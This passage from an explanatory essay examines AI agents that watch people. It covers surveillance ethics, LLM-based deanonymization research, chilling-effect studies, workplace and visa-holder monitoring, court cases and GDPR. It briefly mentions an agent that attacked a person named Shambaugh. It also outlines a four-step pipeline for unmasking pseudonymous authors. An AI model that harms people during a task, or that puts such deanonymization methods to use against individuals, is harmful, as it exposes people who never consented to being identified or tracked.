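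Companies object that reports can expose them to lawsuits and reveal weaknesses to attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved partly because of the risk from attackers. If reporting leads mainly to punishment, companies also have an incentive not to look hard for incidents. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. The US government seems to be moving the same way. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

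Such protection is reasonable if it covers only fines for incidents that a company reports promptly. It shouldn't remove the victim's right to compensation or protect a company that keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it.

None of these reporting rules would clearly have applied to the person running the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and a research group will rarely have a legal duty to report a mistaken email unless it involves personal data. The group can still set its own rule. Every email from the preprint agent could name the person responsible and give an address that people read. If the agent sends a wrong result, that person could send every recipient a correction within two working days and record what went wrong. They should also check whether the same note or instruction affected earlier emails, since those recipients may not know about the error.

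## What constant automated watching does to the people watched

The people whose papers the preprint agent reads every morning usually don't learn that it exists, unlike a clinician who receives a wrong email from it. They are being watched, because the agent monitors their writing without their agreement. Few would object, since they posted their papers for others to read, but some might if the group leader changed one line of the agent's instructions.

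### One mechanism, five targets

| Target | Watch condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A price | "The cell sorter costs less than $90,000" | Emails the lab manager |
| A research topic | "A new paper changes the picture" | Updates the evidence summary |
| A named scientist | "Dr Ferreira posts or revises a preprint" | Alerts a rival lab |
| An employee's messages | "Somebody sounds as if they may leave" | Tells the manager |
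| A visa holder's posts | "A post shows hostility to this country" | Opens a file for an immigration officer |

All five agents could use the same timer, harness, stored state and model. Only the source, the condition and the response differ, so a company that sells the first agent has already built most of the fifth.

Roger Clarke coined the word "dataveillance" in 1986 for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate (*Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page*). His definition offers one test for when automated watching becomes surveillance. The named-scientist agent and the two below it in the table meet the definition, but the price agent doesn't because it monitors no one.

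The topic agent is harder to classify. It reads papers for their content, but it can drift into surveillance of researchers through the notes it keeps. Suppose it saves the note "this lab's remission times are usually too optimistic" and applies it to the lab's next paper. The agent is now keeping a record on particular people and judging them by it, though the group leader never asked for that.

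A student who follows Dr Ferreira's preprints out of admiration also meets Clarke's definition, so meeting it doesn't make the watching wrong. A 2006 definition quoted by REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm, adds a purpose by defining surveillance as systematic attention to personal details "for the sake of control, entitlement, management, influence or protection". This excludes the student but still covers the manager and the immigration officer. The rival lab is a borderline case because it might only want to read the paper, or it might want to publish first.

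The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is about whether information moves in the way people expect in a given setting. As Nissenbaum explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, these expectations depend on who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records. Many people would accept the doctor sharing them with another doctor but not with a marketing company.

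The rival lab passes this test when it reads Dr Ferreira's preprint, because scientists publish for their competitors too. The agent might fail it by sending the same preprint to an immigration officer as evidence of Dr Ferreira's foreign contacts. An agent fails more clearly when it tells a manager about an employee's complaint to a colleague. The visa holder's posts may be public, but Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that watching people in public can still violate their privacy.

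People disagree about what the expectations are, which is a serious objection to the theory. Some employees assume that their employer reads the office chat, while others would be shocked to learn this. Expectations can also shift as monitoring spreads, so that a practice seems acceptable mainly because it is common. The theory is most useful for finding what has changed, such as a new recipient or purpose, but the operator still has to justify the change.

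Together, the two tests suggest that an operator should start asking questions as soon as a watch condition or a note is about a person. The case for stopping is strongest when the agent passes information to someone with power over that person, on terms the person didn't expect.

### What agents add to older monitoring

Employers, banks and governments monitored people long before language models. The largest change is the cost of paying attention to each person.

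Suppose a government wanted to read the recent posts of 55 million people once a week. If staff spent one minute on each person, they would need about 917,000 hours a week, or about 23,000 full-time jobs. At $100,000 a job, this would cost $2.3 billion a year. A model that read 15,000 tokens per person, at $1 per million tokens, would cost about $43 million a year. These prices are rough guesses, but the model would still be much cheaper if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

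Agents can also judge meaning, so they can look for hostility that no keyword would catch. They can also mistake a joke for hostility.

A third change is that an agent can combine sources, such as a forum comment, a conference programme and a job history. It can also keep watching for years. If somebody deletes a post they regret, the agent's note about it remains. An agent can also act on its judgement of a post before any person has read it, although in the best-documented government programme people still appear to make the final decisions.

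### Identifying anonymous authors

Many people rely on pseudonyms to keep their writing separate from the rest of their lives. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works against an agent that can search the web.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's comments and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

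A second test used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't check with certainty. This test is closer to real use, because the scientists hadn't published their identities alongside the interviews.

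For larger collections, Lermen and colleagues split the work into four steps. A model extracts clues from each person's writing, software finds the profiles with the most similar clues, a model reasons about the best candidates, and a confidence score determines whether to name anyone. When they required 99% of the names to be right, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, while an older method without language models linked 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, since the first two steps alone linked only 4.4%. When the task was to link the same person's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the full method succeeded in only 2.8% of cases.

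The high success rates probably overstate the danger to people who take care to hide their identity, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to be anonymous and may mention their employer or city more freely. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary accounts.

If they are right, the errors matter more than the first test suggests. The agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the accounts, or about 740 in every 10,000. If it correctly identified only 20% of more careful users instead of 67%, and still named the wrong person for 7.4%, it would produce 2,000 right names and 740 wrong ones per 10,000 accounts, so 27% of the names would be wrong. Each wrong name would attribute a stranger's posts to somebody who may never have visited the site.

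A monitoring agent can try again whenever the person posts, and each post may add a clue. These tests didn't measure that advantage. Writing style also provides clues, and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) examines agents that use it. The obvious defence is to write less, but that is itself a loss for the person.

### Whether people censor themselves

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they fear the consequences of being watched. Much of the research concerns June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance.

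The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Views fell by nearly 30%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the revelations, people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

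Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so anything else that changed around June 2013 could have affected the results. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and readers were moving from computers to phones. Comparison terms and articles reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked all of them whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. The reminder mainly affected people who considered surveillance justified. They became less willing to comment when they thought that most others disagreed with them. The experiment measured what people said they would do about a fictional post, rather than what they did.

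The legal scholar David Sklansky (2014) argued that little evidence supported the broader claim that surveillance stunts people's thinking and individuality. He pointed out that people keep expressing themselves freely online even though they know companies and governments may be watching. Sören Preibusch (2015) found that internet users had hardly adopted more private habits after Snowden's revelations.

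These findings are compatible, since people may avoid a few sensitive searches without changing their general habits, and those with the most to lose may change the most. The research gives good reason to expect some self-censorship on risky subjects, but no reliable estimate of how much an AI agent would cause. An agent would cause no self-censorship while it stayed secret, but if it were widely announced, it could silence even people it never watches.

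### Employees

Research on workplace monitoring is more extensive. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring. Monitoring was essentially unrelated to performance (a correlation of −0.01) and was associated with slightly more stress (0.11). Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found the same two correlations. They also found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more likely to break rules or slack off (0.09).

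A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people, so the average harm is small. But monitoring does not improve performance on average, which weakens the case for using it to make people work harder. These averages can hide large effects in particular workplaces. The two analyses also drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Ravid and colleagues found that employees viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive.

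Most of those studies concern older methods, such as recorded calls and computer logs. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people react differently to a machine. In one experiment, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. More than 30% of those under AI monitoring criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person, and they also produced fewer ideas. People objected less when the AI was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. These were short tasks with strangers, and employees might get used to an AI monitor over months or come to resent it more.

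Neither meta-analysis applies directly to an agent that reads private messages to predict who will resign. Such an agent is more invasive than counting completed calls, and it is designed to be secret because employees who knew about it would write differently. An employer can more easily justify an agent that looks only for leaked passwords and tells the employee when it finds one.

### Visa holders

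Since 2019, the US State Department has required visa applicants, roughly 15 million a year, to list their social media accounts, according to the Brennan Center's *Timeline of Social Media Monitoring for Vetting*. This check on applications had become a standing task, much like the preprint agent's, by August 2025, when the department told the Associated Press that everyone with a valid visa, more than 55 million people, was subject to "continuous vetting". Lee (2025) reported in *Trump administration vetting all 55 million U.S. visa holders in growing crackdown* that the reviews would include social media accounts.

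The department says it aims to find people who have overstayed, committed crimes, threatened public safety or supported terrorism. It said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas since January 2025, about 4,000 of them because the holders had broken the law and 200 to 300 for reasons related to terrorism. The administration reported 100,000 visa revocations for all of 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Touts 100,000 Visa Cancellations in 2025*, and the department has since opened a Continuous Vetting Center. In March 2026 it extended social media checks to applicants for more types of visa, including those for religious workers and fiancés of US citizens, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026).

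How much of this work AI does is less clear. Three labour unions are suing the government over the monitoring. UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes a news report that a programme called Catch and Revoke includes "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of students' accounts. The unions allege that the process works as follows:

1. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security search for views that the government dislikes, such as criticism of Israel or of the Trump administration.
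2. They send some of their reports to the State Department, whose officials also search for themselves.
3. Those officials decide whether to revoke a visa or declare that the person's presence harms foreign policy.
4. Homeland Security can then arrest the person and begin deportation.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Even by the unions' account, people make the decisions in the third step. The AI mainly widens the search, and the unions argue that this is enough to make it dangerous, because it lets the government examine far more people than its staff could read about.

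The unions say that members have deleted accounts, left leadership roles and stayed away from protests, and that some citizens have gone quiet to protect relatives who are not citizens. The unions have an interest in showing harm, but other plaintiffs report similar fears. CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules* describes a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper, which said that some international students were afraid to speak out. These accounts don't isolate the effect of monitoring, because the government also arrested people and publicly threatened others. People may fear arrest far more than being monitored, though the monitoring determines who is at risk.

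### What the courts have decided

People who sue over surveillance in US federal courts must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. This is difficult when the injury is self-censorship. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" from the mere existence of army surveillance was not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only suspect. People who can't find out whether anyone is watching them therefore find it hard to show standing.

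Some recent cases have failed on standing. In June 2025 two documentary film organisations lost an appeals court challenge to the duty to disclose social media accounts because they hadn't alleged that winning would remedy their injuries, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). The government also argued that the three unions lacked standing, as Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* records. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case, which lets it continue but doesn't decide whether the monitoring is lawful. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions, announced the ruling, and Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, called it their first major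 win.

Courts have gone further where the government punished people for what they said. Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* describes the most advanced of these cases. After a two-week trial, the court found in September 2025 that officials had a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizen students and academics who joined pro-Palestinian protests, in order to chill such speech. In January 2026 the court set the policy aside as unconstitutional. The government's appeal is awaiting argument.

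On 14 July 2026 a court in Washington temporarily blocked the government from imposing visa penalties on researchers, fact-checkers and content moderators because of their work (Knight Institute, 2026, *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers*). On 28 August a California judge, Noel Wise, ruled that the laws the government had used to cancel students' visas over pro-Palestinian advocacy were unconstitutional. She warned that democracy is weaker when people "must self-censor and 'behave'" to avoid retaliation (Raymond, 2026, *Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*).

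These rulings limit what officials may do after they find a post, but none stopped officials from searching for posts. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, notes that the July order left the review of applicants' social media in place. The unions' case matters because it challenges the surveillance itself.

### Errors the watched person never hears about

A false alarm from an agent that watches people can harm someone who may not know the agent exists, whereas one from the preprint agent wastes two minutes of the group leader's time. When real threats are rare, most alerts may be wrong, as with alerts about rare papers. If one visa holder in 10,000 posed a real threat, an agent that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless people for every dangerous one.

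Simple matching has already caused such errors. In spring 2025, US officials checked the names of foreign students against a federal law enforcement database and acted on the matches. Bloomberg Tax reports that many of the students who lost their visas had never been convicted or even charged. Officials ended the legal status of Suguru Onda, a doctoral student at Brigham Young University, whose record held little more than speeding tickets and a dismissed fishing citation. They restored it after he sued, which he could do because he had heard about the decision and found a lawyer.

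Often the people watched can't see the harm clearly enough to contest it. Suppose an employee writes "I can't do this any more" to a colleague about a spreadsheet, and the agent saves the note "may be planning to leave". Three months later, the manager gives a project to somebody else. The employee sees only that she wasn't chosen, and the manager may not remember why he had doubts about her. The agent's later runs treat its interpretation as fact, and the only person who could correct the note doesn't know it exists.

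Operators can't easily discover these mistakes. The manager never learns that the employee would have stayed and done the project well, so the error looks like a sensible precaution. The preprint group can check its agent against papers with known results, but a manager has no record of who was secretly planning to resign.

Watched people therefore need to know about the agent, see the notes it has stored about them, correct those notes, and have them deleted when they are no longer useful. The operator can make this easier by storing the original message with every note about a person and giving each note an expiry date. Before anyone acts on a note, the person it describes should have a chance to reply. The research group can avoid most of the problem by having its agent keep notes about papers and not about their authors.

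### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns several of these interests into legal rights. It covers public posts and authors' names as well as private messages.

| Article | What it requires | The difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An organisation must collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one | The operator can change the purpose by rewriting one sentence |
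| 14 | If the data came from somewhere other than the person, the organisation must normally inform the person within a month | An agent may read about thousands of people |
| 22 | People have a right not to face solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions | A manager may approve the agent's verdict without checking it |
| 35 | An organisation must assess the risks before it begins high-risk processing | The operator may not foresee what the agent will record |

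Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. The organisation must then protect people in other ways, such as publishing the information. The preprint group wouldn't have to write to forty sets of authors every morning, but it should have a web page that describes the agent and gives a contact address. An employer could hardly use this exception, because it has every employee's address.

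Article 22 would offer little protection if any human approval were enough to avoid it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's rating of how likely an employee is to resign could count as a decision if the manager nearly always follows it. Articles 15 and 16 give people the right to see and correct their data, but people can use these rights only if they know whom to ask.

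Employees have some further protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It found that the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. The AI Act also bans most systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, but the ban does not cover an agent that looks for unhappiness in written messages.

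The largest gap concerns monitoring by individuals, because the GDPR doesn't apply to a purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly, holding that it didn't cover a Swedish woman who published details about her colleagues on a website (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). But it is unclear whether the exemption covers a man who sets an agent to follow his former partner's public posts, work out where she is each evening, and save the results for him alone.

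When lawmakers wrote the exemption, keeping such a file took a person many hours a week, but an agent can now do it for a few dollars. Stalking laws might apply, but many require the victim to suffer fear or distress, and she may not know about the agent. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so the agent's provider may be the best place to intervene. The provider could refuse standing tasks that track a private individual's movements, though its software would have to distinguish tracking the former partner from following a band's tour dates.

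The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, but it generally doesn't protect visa holders.

### When watching helps

Banks already monitor card payments for fraud, and most customers are glad of it. They fare better than people under most other kinds of monitoring because they benefit directly, learn about an alert within minutes, and can correct a false one by replying to a text message.

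Safety monitoring can help people who don't know it is happening. In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration said it was investigating reports of new cancers in patients who had received CAR-T therapies. It had found the cases in clinical trial data and side-effect reports, and it later required a warning on the treatments. An agent that read such reports every day might spot a similar pattern sooner, and it would need patients' medical details but not their names.

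Error-checking in science is useful too, but less comfortable for those checked. Statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistent result in about half the papers its developers examined. In 2016 a researcher used it to post automated reports on some 50,000 papers to a public discussion site. Some psychologists welcomed this, but the German Psychological Society complained that the reports could damage authors' reputations and that the program sometimes raised false alarms. It would be fairer for an agent to send its findings to the authors first and publish their replies with the report. Checking published papers fits Nissenbaum's test well, because scientists publish their results for others to check.

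Agents can also help citizens watch the powerful. In Brazil, volunteers built Rosie, a program that checks politicians' expense claims and publicly posts questions about suspicious ones. Expense records are public so that people can question them, and a deputy who is wrongly flagged can see the accusation and answer it. A ban on automated watching would end this kind of scrutiny and do little to restrain governments, which often write exceptions for themselves. Rules on notice, correction and the use of the results would barely affect Rosie but would rule out the manager's secret agent.
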